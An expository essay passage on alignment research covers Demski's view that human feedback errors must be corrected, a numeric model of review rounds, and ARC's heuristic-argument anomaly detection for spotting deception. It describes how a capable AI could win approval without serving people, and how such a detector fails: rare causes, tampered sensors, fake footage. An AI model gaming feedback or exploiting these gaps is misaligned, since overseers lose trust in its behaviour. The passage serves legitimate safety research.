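Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, considers correcting human error essential to the approach. Criticising a proposal to give AI systems an ethical prior by training them on examples of ethical behaviour, he argued that if the examples can teach the behaviour, designers can use them in ordinary training, and turning them into a prior only adds difficulty. A learned prior is worth the added difficulty when feedback does not show clearly how a system should change. People are often bad at saying what they want, so a capable system could earn their approval without giving them what they want. A useful prior must therefore include information about how human feedback goes wrong.

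Demski also points out that a prior scores models, not situations. Applying a prior that favoured respect for life would mean examining a neural network and judging how far it had that quality. Testing the network on scenarios and comparing its choices with people's would only repeat what ordinary training does.

A machine needs evidence about people's errors to learn how their feedback goes wrong. If that evidence comes from people, it contains errors too, and correcting those requires more evidence of the same kind. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and mistakes, so people's behaviour alone cannot end this regress.

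The regress does less damage if each round of correction removes more errors than it introduces. Suppose that 10% of people's judgments are wrong, and that reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong ones but also mistakenly reverse 2% of the right ones. After one review, 3.8% are wrong. After a second with the same rates, 2.7% are wrong. Further reviews bring the figure towards 2.4%, the level at which reviewers introduce errors as fast as they remove them.

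This calculation assumes that reviewers are equally likely to notice every error. If reviewers always share some errors, no number of reviews will remove them. Nelson Goodman's method of adjusting rules and cases to each other has the same limit. It avoids appealing to an endless series of higher authorities, but it can settle on a mistake that fits with everything else people believe.

### Explanations that nobody has to understand

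Another way to avoid people's errors is to judge explanations without asking anyone whether they are plausible. Mathematicians already do this when they check a proof by computer. According to its web page, the text of Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is mainly AI-generated and people understand "some parts" of it, but this does not make the proof less valid.

Few facts about a neural network's behaviour have proofs of this kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has therefore looked for a weaker formal argument, called a heuristic argument. It estimates how often something happens by treating events as independent until there is a reason not to. The estimate can be wrong, but a computer can calculate it and measure how much of a pattern the argument accounts for.

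ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* explains the idea with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. A glider is a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Imagine scientists who know nothing about the rules and see only the readings of two sensors, A and B. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps. It actually does so on 0.01%, a hundred times as often. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B, and they train a model that predicts the readings. The procedure then has three steps:

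1. Search inside the model for an argument that accounts for the pattern. A simple one is that five cells sometimes happen to form a glider, that the path ahead is usually empty, and that the glider then reaches A and, 100 steps later, B. This predicts a rate of 0.004%, which is 40 times the rate expected by chance.
2. When the pattern appears in a new case, check whether the events in the argument happened, namely that a glider formed and met no obstacle.
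3. If they did not, flag the case as a possible coincidence or deception.

The scientists never need to know what a glider is. In ARC's intended application, the sensors are cameras and the pattern is footage of safe and happy people, which usually appears because safe and happy people are in front of the cameras. If a screen produced the footage instead, that explanation would not apply, and the system would raise an alarm however convincing the footage was.

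One difficulty is that a pattern can have several causes. Gliders might account for 99.99% of the link between the sensors, and some other object for the other 0.01%. If an argument covered both causes, cases produced by the second object would be approved. The hope in *Eliciting latent knowledge* was that the simplest argument would leave out such rare causes. ARC later judged that this does not always work and turned to a different test, which flags a new case if any argument explains at least, say, 99.9% of the pattern in training without covering that case.

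The stricter test could flag every new case, because each has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of distant cells. An argument restricted to cases without that feature still explains almost all the training data but does not cover the new case. ARC hopes to exclude such restrictions because they play no part in the reasoning, but this requires a precise account of what an argument uses. More basically, ARC was only tentatively optimistic that one can measure how far a heuristic argument covers a particular case. It thought this was possible for one scheme, cumulant propagation, but did not know how generally this was true.

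Unusual causes are another problem. A glider gun is an arrangement of cells that produces a stream of gliders. The scientists would want to count these as gliders, but in the original argument gliders form by chance at the start, so the system would treat them as anomalies. ARC suggested looking for the latest common cause of the two readings, which would be the moving glider rather than the way it formed. ARC was not sure this would work, and said that an anomaly detector would be useful but would not solve the problem of eliciting what a model knows.

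Someone who had seen a few gliders would immediately recognise one that came from a gun, because they would expect an object to be the same kind of thing wherever it came from. A human prior supplies this kind of expectation, which a formal criterion has to reconstruct. The formal method also needs people to choose which pattern the system should explain, set the threshold, and make sure that nobody tampered with the sensors in the training data. If a screen had been in front of the camera from the beginning, the method would learn that a screen is the normal reason for seeing happy people.
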